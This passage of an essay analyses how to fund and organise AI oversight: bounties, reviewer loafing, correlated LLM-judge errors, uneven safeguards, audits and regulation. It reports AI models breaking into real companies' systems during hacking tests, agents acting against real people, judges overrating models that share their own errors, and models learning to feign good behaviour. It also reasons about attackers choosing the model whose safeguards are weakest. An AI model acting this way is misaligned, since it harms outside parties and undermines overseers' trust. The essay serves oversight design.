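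Incident databases collect publicly known cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, often from news reports. They bring scattered reports together, but they also reproduce the press's uneven coverage. A failure that embarrasses a famous company may produce 50 articles, while a hundred small errors in benefit letters may produce none. These databases are therefore better for establishing that a kind of failure has happened than for estimating how often it happens.

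At a public testing event, a crowd spends a few hours or days trying to make a model misbehave. Their efforts add up if the participants have different languages, jobs and ideas, but mostly overlap if everyone begins with the same well-known tricks. For example, 2,000 people might submit 3,000 reports, of which the judges confirm 600. If those 600 reports describe 40 distinct faults, and the developer already knew about 25 of them, the event found 15 new faults. A funder can't work this out if the organiser publishes only the number of participants.

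A bounty programme pays outsiders for each fault the organiser confirms. Companies have long used bounties for security bugs, and an AI developer can offer them for biased or dangerous outputs too. Bounties bring in people who have no stake in the system. If only the first person to report a fault gets paid, searchers also have a reason to look where others have not.

### What software bug bounties show

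Software bug bounties provide evidence of how much extra searchers contribute. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, where organisations pay researchers for finding security bugs. The number of rewarded bugs grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. No single researcher could find most of the bugs in a programme.

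The exponent probably overstates the benefit of adding researchers. If a piece of software has a fixed number of bugs and researchers search independently, doubling the number of researchers can at most double the number of bugs found, and it will usually do less because some researchers will find the same bugs. An exponent above 1 suggests that the programmes differed in other ways. Programmes that are larger, have more bugs or pay more may attract more researchers, or researchers may attract one another, as Maillart and colleagues think they do. The comparison between programmes therefore doesn't show how many more bugs a programme would find if it doubled its number of researchers.

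The evidence that individual researchers' returns diminish is more useful to a funder. By Maillart and colleagues' measure, a researcher's expected payoff within one programme falls by about two thirds between the first bug and the tenth, even though rewards rise. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rises by about half, so it pays researchers to move on to another programme. Discoveries also peak soon after a programme opens and then decline. On the average curve, weekly finds after 32 weeks are about a quarter of those in the first week.

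Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers are complements rather than substitutes, because each brings skills and a way of thinking that the others lack. They would spend money on recruiting new researchers instead of retaining those who have done well. They criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to select and hire a few experts, since people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest. They also recommend drawing researchers' attention to major updates, when new code is likely to contain new bugs.

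New bounty programmes take some of their searchers from old ones. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to every existing programme. A funder who opens a bounty for one AI system should therefore subtract some of the reports that other bounties lose when estimating how much the new one adds.

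How much of this carries over to AI is a matter of judgement, and the exponent of 1.10 that Maillart and colleagues found should not be applied to it. The data end in February 2016 and cover only programmes that published their rewards. A security researcher can usually show that a bug exists by repeating it, whereas an AI model may give a biased answer once in 50 attempts, and people may disagree about whether it is biased. Paying per bug also does little to account for severity, and a crowd could find 200 trivial faults while missing the one that an expert in biological weapons would have caught. On the other hand, finding a security bug takes programming skill, whereas a Somali speaker can notice a mistranslated question without any. The case for recruiting varied people is therefore at least as good for AI as for software.

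### Checking less because somebody else checks

Adding up efforts assumes that the first checker works just as hard after a second is added. Psychologists use the term social loafing for the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. It resembles free riding, though it may not be deliberate.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each participant had two other tasks while watching an automated system diagnose the state of a series of reaction chambers. Fully checking a diagnosis meant opening two sets of raw data. Half the participants worked alone. The others learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same process, and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

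Over 48 minutes, people who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85. Between them, the two partners covered an average of 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. If both partners had checked as many as the solo participants and their checks had been independent, they would have covered about 137. The pairs did better in the first eight minutes, but that lead almost disappeared as people who worked alone began checking more.

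This experiment measured effort rather than missed failures, because the machine never made a mistake. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person did. The effect largely vanished when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs had an advantage over individuals.

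In an earlier experiment by Domeinski and colleagues (2007), which Cymek and colleagues summarise, people who thought they had a partner made fewer checks and had a higher risk of missing failures. The experiment could not show whether pairs did better overall, because people who worked alone were checking almost as much as the task allowed.

Larger teams could be worse still. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan that assumes each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. On that assumption, teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. It would be rash to use an assumed figure to set the size of a review team.

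A second person can improve results even when sharing the work reduces effort. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither showed signs of loafing, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, she spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

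The difficulty of the task may explain part of the difference. One diligent person could check nearly everything in the control room, so a second person seemed unnecessary, whereas people searching the images knew that targets were easy to miss. Cymek also describes a document-checking experiment in which second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. A second reviewer may therefore contribute less as the first check improves, if they know how good it is.

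None of these experiments involved reviewers of a modern AI model, but they suggest inexpensive precautions for the city that has two people read each benefit letter. The city can hide the first reader's verdict from the second and tell both that it will measure what share of the errors each of them catches. Real errors may be too rare for a fair measurement, but the city could plant a few. Cymek notes that airports already insert fake threats into baggage scans so that screeners encounter threats more often, and the results could also serve as individual feedback.

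### Ten opinions worth two

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers or pick the better of two. Judges are cheap to run, so a developer can use ten of them and average their scores. The average becomes more accurate only to the extent that the judges make different errors.

Let each judge's error have a variance of 1, and let the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance is then common to all the judges, and half is peculiar to each. Averaging ten judges shrinks the peculiar half to 0.05 but leaves the common half at 0.5, so the average has a variance of 0.55. Independent judges would need only 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, to do as well. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

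*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Judges | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

However many judges a funder adds, the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two.

Real judges are well inside this range. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. In a larger set of 349 models, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

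Shared errors also bias the verdict. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 9 judges across 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. They also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

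Researchers have since applied the effective-number formula to whole panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel.

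Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Ten judges, made from five freely available models with two sets of instructions each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. In this comparison, the better judges made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes were shared.

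Such panels make the task more like best-shot, as heavy overlap does with human reviewers. A vote can do worse than the best judge, because several mediocre judges can overrule a good one. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-judge panels from its five best judges of whether an answer was correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time with a third of the computation. A funder who can identify that judge in advance may as well use it alone.

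A panel whose members have little independence can still beat its best member, particularly if the members are about equally good. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every member. This effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, but, as Hossain and colleagues warn, it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

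Developers who combine several safety methods face a similar problem, because methods that fail in the same conditions protect little better than one method alone. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment methods (ways of training or designing a system to behave as intended) against seven conditions that might defeat them.

Three of the methods are easy to apply to current models: training on people's ratings, training on an AI model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions. One is extreme or sudden progress in capability, because people can't accurately rate work far beyond their own skills, and a sudden jump could leave the AI rater or the weaker supervisor too far behind the model it is training. Another is a model that learns early in training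 to pretend to be well behaved. Two other methods are having AI systems debate each other before a human judge and altering a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one condition that clearly defeats both, which is that good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous elsewhere.

These methods mostly prevent faults rather than find them, so they are not strictly oversight. The comparison also rests on argument, not tests, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. But it gives a funder a reason to prefer a somewhat less reliable method with different weaknesses over another version of the usual one.

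### Paying for faults that somebody confirms

Under summation, a funder who buys some checking outright may only replace checking that others would have done anyway. A subsidy on each additional unit avoids this because it changes the point at which people stop. In the earlier model with ten identical cities, paying 90% of the cost of every unit would lead them to do the optimal amount voluntarily. In practice, the funder can't easily see whether a city spent its hours looking for faults, and a bounty solves this by paying for results.

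Bounties have to rise as faults become harder to find. If a search costs a researcher £500 and has a 5% chance of turning up a new fault, a bounty below £10,000 isn't worth her time. Once the chance has fallen to 1%, she needs £50,000. Maillart and colleagues describe a scheme by the security researcher Andy Ozment that raises the reward steadily until somebody reports a bug. A researcher who waits can earn more but may lose the reward to a faster rival. The organiser doesn't have to guess the right reward, but must still choose the starting amount and how fast it rises.

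Whoever pays the bounty shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as a fault. A developer can save money and avoid embarrassment by dismissing a report of bias as a matter of opinion. An independent panel could rule on disputed reports, using a definition the developer published before the search began.

If checking a report costs £50 of staff time and a confirmed fault is worth £2,000, reports are worth checking as long as at least one in 40 is genuine. But this calculation understates the harm bad reports do when staff time is fixed, because checking them leaves less time for genuine ones. Suppose the staff can check 200 reports a month, and 200 arrive, of which 50 are genuine. A publicity campaign then brings in another 300, of which 15 are genuine. If the staff pick 200 of the 500 at random, they will find about 26 genuine faults instead of 50.

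A language model can write a convincing report about a fault that doesn't exist, so this problem is likely to grow. Organisers can ask for exact steps that reproduce the fault, or at least for the number of attempts and failures. They can also read reports from people with a good record first, but that would shut out the newcomers whom Maillart and colleagues most want to recruit. Reserving perhaps a fifth of staff time for first-time reporters would avoid this. Maillart and colleagues suggest that organisers reduce rewards temporarily when they are overloaded. Cutting only the reward for trivial faults would discourage fewer useful reporters than a general cut.

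### Protecting outside testers

Someone who tests a model without the developer's permission may break its terms of use, lose her account, or face a claim under computer misuse laws. These risks can deter testers from reporting problems. If a tester expects to earn £400 after expenses but sees a 1% chance of a £60,000 legal bill, the expected loss of £600 is enough to keep her out. The developer could pay more, but a cautious person would want far more than another £200 to risk ruin, and a written promise not to sue would cost the developer much less.

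The risk also affects who takes part. A university or security company can ask its lawyers, but a benefits adviser who has noticed something odd about Somali applications probably can't. Without protection, small and unusual contributors drop out first, and under summation their contributions are the reason to involve many people.

Even very secretive organisations can give such permission. In March 2016 the Pentagon announced a programme that, according to Maillart and colleagues, offered hackers rewards for breaking into its systems and reporting how. An AI developer could promise not to sue people who test in good faith or close their accounts, provided they don't keep other people's data and they stop once they have shown that the fault exists. It should also let them publish after a fixed period. Software security researchers usually give the owner time to repair a bug before making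 it public, but if the developer can extend that time indefinitely, the public may never hear of the fault.

A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, other companies or people whose data a test exposes. Legislation could cover more of these cases. It would also protect people who test companies that refuse to promise anything, which may be the companies that most need testing.

### Putting the reports together

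If thirty cities each use their own complaint form, they can easily miss a pattern that a shared form would make obvious. The shared form needs to record the version of the system, the language, what the system was doing, what went wrong and, where possible, how often. The developer should supply the number of decisions of each kind, so that analysts can turn complaint counts into rates. One organisation then has to look for patterns and have the authority to ask for a repair.

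How duplicate reports should be treated depends on what they are evidence of. Once somebody has shown that the system misreads redundancy payments, a second demonstration is wasted work. But if the question is whether Somali applications go wrong unusually often, each further case adds evidence, and software that merges similar reports would erase the pattern. Repeated reports of the same letter by the same person still count as one case.

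With pooling, a city that expects the other 29 to report may not bother, as in the control-room experiments. Publishing how many cases each city reviewed, along with how many faults it reported, would show its contribution without rewarding it for inventing faults.

### Choosing reviewers who differ

Adding a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the others' can help a group more than adding one who makes slightly fewer mistakes. Company names are a poor guide to which AI judges will make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counts of providers or model families may overstate a group's diversity, and that an audit should compare the models' behaviour. In SynthAVE's panel, judges from the same family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found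 that frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from Google alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing families did not by itself restore independence when all the judges received the same instructions.

The dependable method, which Hossain and colleagues recommend, is to test the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers and see which mistakes they share. Their results show why accuracy and difference both matter. Adding five weaker models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. On a test where the frontier models were much more accurate, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while three of the frontier models alone reached 93.3%. On a test of safety preferences, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed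 panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

Weaker judges may be more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for voting on them. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If a person had reviewed the 681 items on which the judges disagreed and always decided correctly, 29 errors would have remained, compared with 280 after a majority vote. No reviewer is always right, and reviewing two thirds of the cases may cost more than the judges were meant to save. A funder who can't pay for that review would have got almost the same accuracy from the best judge alone as from the majority vote.

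## When every checkpoint must hold

An oversight task is weakest-link if a fault can reach people through the least guarded route and stronger checks on one route cannot make up for weak checks on another. Few AI cases meet both conditions exactly. The first usually requires someone to steer faults towards the weak route, and the second fails wherever a careful party can recheck a careless one's work.

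### Developers with uneven safeguards

Suppose a criminal wants an AI model to help him attack a power company. Four developers sell models that reliably refuse, and a fifth sells one with safeguards that are easy to evade. He will use the fifth, and stricter refusals at the other four would not stop him. The same reasoning applies when some countries have weaker laws than others, and it is why Blomquist and colleagues propose basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI.

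This case is only approximately weakest-link, because models differ in how much they can help an attacker. Suppose the most capable model would raise his chance of success by 20 percentage points, but its safeguards fail only 5% of the time, so his expected gain is 1 point. A less capable model would add only 4 points, but its safeguards fail half the time, so he expects to gain 2 points and chooses that one. If the failure rate of the most capable model rose to 15%, his expected gain from it would be 3 points, and it would become the weak link even though its safeguards were still much better than the other model's. A funder who ranks developers by their safeguards alone could therefore fund the wrong one.

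These figures are for a single attempt. A safeguard that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts, so a developer also has to notice people who keep trying.

Open-weight models are a separate route past the checkpoints, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run and cannot supervise what users do afterwards. According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), the American government told developers in August 2026 that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover such models. How much this exclusion matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

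Accidents don't follow the same rule as deliberate misuse. If one developer has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a year and four others have 2% each, the chance of at least one accident is 17%. Halving the risk at the riskiest developer lowers this to 12%, and halving it at one of the others lowers it to 16%, so the safer developers can still reduce the overall risk by taking more care.

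### Organisations that deploy the same model

Ten cities that pay housing benefit from one fund are a strict weakest-link case if forgers know which city is laxest and no other city can recheck its decisions. If each city has its own budget instead, a forgery that succeeds in one costs the others nothing. Stricter checks in one city then push forgers towards its neighbours, and cities may do more checking than is best for all ten because each tries not to be the laxest. A funder who paid for still more checking would add to that excess.

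Organisations can also share data rather than money. Suppose ten cities each have an AI system that can look up any tenant in a common register. An attacker who takes control of the system in the laxest city can read the records of all ten, and the other nine can't prevent it. If each system could look up only its own city's tenants, the attacker would get one city's records instead of ten, and most of the weakest-link structure would be gone.

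Such a limit resembles the inner dyke that Brooks lets his islanders build. In one of his cases, one owner cares so little about flooding that the two owners are better off in total if the other encloses only his own land than if they build a common dyke. It is therefore worth checking whether the careful parties can isolate themselves easily before making everyone meet a common standard.

### One contractor, several developers

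In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates how well models can hack. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* names the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

Google's incidents happened in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model was supposed to attack a fictional company inside a closed test environment. The environment had internet access by mistake, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini used basic techniques to get into the systems of three companies, and stopped when it identified them as real. Meta traced its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave Meta's model internet access. Irregular's chief executive,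 Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at a Bloomberg conference, and said the company had fixed the problem within a day.

Irregular was a single route that all four developers used, rather than the weakest of several. That route had several safeguards: Irregular's isolation of the test, any check the developer made of that isolation, monitoring during the run, and the model's own restraint. Any of these could have prevented a break-in, so they were backups for one another. The case still looks like a weakest-link failure because one contractor's mistake undid the precautions of four large companies.

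The backups seem to have failed partly because each side relied on the other. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear what each side expected. If a contractor leaves 5% of tests badly isolated and the developer independently catches four out of five of those, 1% of tests run unprotected. If the developer doesn't check because it assumes the contractor has isolated the tests properly, the figure is 5%.

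The structure across contractors is also only close to weakest-link. One contractor's care can't protect a test that another contractor runs, so the second condition holds. But a model that reaches the internet by accident hasn't searched for the laxest contractor, so the risks add up as they do for accidents at developers. The British AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate failure, which repairing Irregular's setup would not have prevented. The institute had deliberately given AI agents internet access, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its testing.

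Finding the faults was closer to a best-shot problem. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, while Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) dates Irregular's notice to the developers concerned to late July, about two months after Google's incidents. The victims were not a dependable check either, since two of the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

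That last detail comes from SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, which argues that a developer should be able to ask, months later, whether its own tests used a setup that turned out to be faulty. One thorough review could then protect every customer, but the contractor would have to record which configuration each test ran on.

Testers could also adopt a common minimum standard. In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that they can revoke quickly and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on the model's instructions or built-in safeguards. This warning fits the OpenAI case with Irregular, in which the model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

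### Weak members in a team of AI agents

In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the weakest-link rule directly on AI agents. They gave language models the five roles of a software team (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality tester) and asked each team to write the computer game Snake. They scored each game on six functions and ran each arrangement about ten times. With a strong model, Qwen Plus, in every role, the team completed all six functions. The researchers then gave one role after another to a weaker model.

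A weak engineer alone reduced the completion rate to zero, while a weak member in any other role lowered it by less. A team with several weak members did worse than a team with any one of them, and the losses roughly multiplied. For example, if three weak members would each separately reduce completion to 80%, the expected rate for a team with all three is about 51% when losses multiply and 80% under a pure weakest-link rule. So the weakest member alone determined the team's performance only when that member was the engineer.

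The evidence for multiplication is thin. Xu and colleagues added the weak members in a fixed order, and once the engineer was weak, completion was zero whatever the others did. Only the teams with two or three weak members really tested the rule for completion, although other pairs of models gave similar results. The task was also simple and mostly involved building something rather than overseeing it.

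The quality tester is the closest thing to a check in this experiment. A weak tester lowered the completion rate but made the team look more efficient, because it found fewer problems for the engineer to fix. An organisation that judges its teams by output per pound spent could easily reward its least careful reviewer.

### How groups play the weakest-link game

Hirshleifer was optimistic about weakest-link because a shirker gains so little. Experiments with larger groups give much less reason for optimism. The best-known is Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and earned in dollars:

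0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. As with the ten cities, any number is a voluntary outcome if everybody chooses it.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds and learned their group's lowest number after each one. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the last round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest number was 1 in every group. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7.

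The payoffs help explain why group size matters. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and believes the others will also choose one of the two. Choosing 7 instead of 1 earns her 60 cents more if all the others choose 7 and 60 cents less if anyone does not, so she should choose 7 only if she thinks it at least 50% likely that they all will. With one partner, she needs to be 50% sure of that person, but with 14 others who decide independently, she needs to be about 95% sure of each. Doubt about a single stranger is therefore enough to make effort collapse, even if nobody in the group is selfish or lazy.

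Organisations that oversee AI may do better than these players, because they can talk to each other and sign contracts, and they have more at stake than a dollar a round. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a group will reach the best outcome just because every member prefers it.

### Restoring confidence

Later experiments tried to prevent or reverse the collapse. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber started with pairs and slowly added people who had seen the earlier rounds. Some of these groups still coordinated well after growing to 12, while groups that started with 12 did badly. Cities could agree to expand in the same way. Two could adopt a strict standard and publish their results, and each newcomer would join only after seeing that the existing members had kept to the standard.

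A temporary reward can also help. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) let groups of four settle into low effort and then raised the payoff for coordinating. Effort rose, though a large increase in the payoff worked no better than a small one. When they later reduced the payoff, effort changed little. A funder may thus be able to stop paying once everybody expects the others to do their share, but only if the problem was doubt about the others. A party that checks too little because checking is expensive will probably return to its old level when the payments stop.

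Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players choose whom to interact with. Even large groups then coordinated fully, mainly because players could exclude anyone who made little effort. In oversight, a shared fund or register could suspend a member that falls below the agreed level. Exclusion is less useful if the excluded party can still harm the rest, as a careless AI developer could.

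Doubt about other parties' costs is easier to remove. Barbieri and Malueg show that if parties can tell one another their exact costs beforehand, no party gains by lying when the others are honest, and honest parties do as well as if everyone had known the costs from the start. Everyone then makes the effort that suits the party with the highest cost. A party that overstates its cost can only lower the common level of effort below the one it wants, and if the party with the highest cost understates it, that party has to do more than it wants. In an example based on their formulas, two parties with private costs achieve on average a third of the protection they would want if it were free, compared with half after honest reports.

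In the model, parties can't all be honest in equilibrium if they can say only whether their costs tend to be high or low. Promising a subsidy for high costs would also undermine honesty, since it gives parties a reason to exaggerate. A funder should therefore verify costs before paying.

### Paying the party with the highest cost

The ten cities with the shared fund show how much a well-placed subsidy can achieve. The city with paper records pays £5,000 for a unit of effort, while the others pay £1,000. That city limits all ten to a 50% catch rate, when 86% would be best.

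The costly city will choose the optimal 1.97 units of effort if each unit costs it £1,400, because extra effort at that level brings it £1,400 per unit, which is 14% of the £10,000 that a catch is worth to it. The subsidy therefore has to be £3,600 per unit, or about £7,100 in total.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of £7,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by every city | 0.69 units | 1.97 units |
| Catch rate | 50% | 86% |
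| Net gain of each low-cost city | £4,300 | £6,600 |
| Net gain of the costly city, including the subsidy | £1,500 | £5,800 |

The nine low-cost cities gain about £20,900 between them. They could pay the whole subsidy and still be £13,900 better off. Each would prefer the other eight to pay, so somebody probably has to collect the money.

Dividing the money equally among the cities would waste most of it. If the funder split the £7,100 into ten grants of £710, each paid in proportion to the city's effort, the costly city's grant would raise the catch rate only to about 58%. The other nine cities would receive about £6,400 in total for work they were willing to do anyway.

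A contract could cost less than a per-unit subsidy. Moving from 0.69 to 1.97 units at its own expense would make the costly city about £2,800 worse off. A grant slightly above that amount would persuade it to sign, provided the funder could check that it did all 1.97 units and take the money back if it did not. A per-unit subsidy makes the city want to reach the right level, though somebody still has to measure its effort to calculate the payment.

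Help in kind may be cheaper still. If the costly city's checks are expensive because it lacks trained staff, a neighbour could check its applications for £1,000 a unit. For £2,300, the neighbour could do the 2.30 units needed for all ten cities to catch 90% of forgeries. If the checks are expensive because the records are on paper, the neighbour's staff would be just as slow, and the money should go towards scanning the records. Scanning would cost more at first but could end the need for a subsidy.

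None of these payments guarantees the higher level. The costly city will do more only if it expects the other nine to match it, so the funder should announce the subsidy to all ten and get each to commit to the new level.

### Minimum standards and inspection

A government could order all ten cities to do 1.97 units, but without a subsidy the costly city would lose £1,200 overall, so it would probably lobby against the rule or cheat. The strictest standard it could meet without a loss is about 1.59 units, which catches 80% of forgeries. A stricter standard needs to come with money or help for whoever finds it hardest to meet. Courts can also set a kind of minimum by holding careless parties liable for harm.

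An inspector who wants to enforce the standard has to find the weakest party. If she visits three of the ten cities at random, she has a 70% chance of missing the costly one, and she can infer little about the total from a good average for those three. She would do better to start with cities that have high costs, small staffs or unusually many successful claims. The expected penalty also has to exceed the gain from cheating. The costly city would save about £2,800 by returning to its old level, so with a 30% chance of inspection the fine has to be more than about £9,000.

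The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well national authorities supervise their airlines. The United States runs a similar programme for countries whose airlines fly there. If a country's regulator falls short of international standards, its airlines can't add new services to the United States. When American officials downgraded Mexico in 2021, even well-run Mexican airlines faced this restriction until the country regained its rating in 2023. This gave them a strong reason to press their government for better supervision.

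An inspecting country can withhold an airline's permission to land, but people who download a model don't need permission in the same way. Countries could still restrict public purchases, access to computing power or commercial sales, though it is uncertain whether they could agree to do so.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028. Mandatory audits suit a weakest-link task better than voluntary ones because the developers with the worst safeguards are the least likely to volunteer. But the law would not cover a smaller developer below its threshold, even if that developer were the weak link.

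The law could also create a new weak link among the auditors. If developers can choose who audits them, those with something to hide will look for the most lenient firm. Illinois would then need to inspect the auditors, as happens to national regulators in aviation, starting with those that rarely find problems. The delay until 2028 gives the state time to set a standard for auditors.

### A floor in the wrong place

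A minimum standard can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong party. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the interaction between a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The creator invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

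In a simple version, the creator contributes *a* and the specialist *b*, so the product's safety is *a* + *b*. If they split the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

creator: ½(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

specialist: ½(*a* + *b*) − *b*²

Without regulation, each contributes 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the finished product up to 0.49, slightly below the safety level it already reaches. The creator then contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist does all the work and stops at 0.49. The creator's payoff rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the product is less safe than it was without the requirement.

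The loss can be larger. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone reduces safety, and a floor of 0.4 would reduce it by a fifth. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of model, for any revenue split that gives both a share, some floor below the unregulated level backfires.

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone would double the product's safety, but it would leave the specialist with a payoff of zero, and any further cost would drive it out of business. A floor for each party works better. If the creator has to reach 0.5 by itself and the finished product has to reach 1, each contributes 0.5 and earns 0.25. The product is then twice as safe as it would be without regulation, and both companies earn more. They could not achieve this with a promise, because once the creator had invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had agreed to.

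The floor therefore has to apply to both the creator and the specialist, and require more of each than they would do voluntarily. Illinois puts its audit duty on large developers, so it avoids the arrangement most likely to backfire, which is a rule that covers only the hospitals and cities that adapt models.

Efforts in this model add up, so it is not a weakest-link model. The creator can relax only because the specialist makes up for it. If each company were the only one able to prevent a particular kind of fault, the specialist couldn't replace the creator's work, and this reason for backfiring would disappear. The model also assumes that revenue rises with safety, that a single number can represent safety and that nobody breaks the rules. Its prediction about who relaxes is more useful than its exact numbers.

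### Sending a few auditors against a strategic opponent

An overseer with too few auditors has to leave some routes unwatched, and an opponent may be able to guess which ones. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose treating this as a Stackelberg security game. The defender commits to a plan for using its auditors, and the attacker learns the plan before choosing where to strike. The plan can be random, so the attacker knows the odds that each target is watched but not where the auditors will be on a given day. Air marshals, the United States Coast Guard and the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols.

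Suppose one auditor can watch one of three benefit offices each day and catches any forgery there. A successful forgery would bring £50,000 at the first office, £30,000 at the second and £20,000 at the third. If she always watches the first, the forger goes to the second and takes £30,000. If she picks an office at random each day, with equal chances, he tries the first and expects two thirds of £50,000, or about £33,300.

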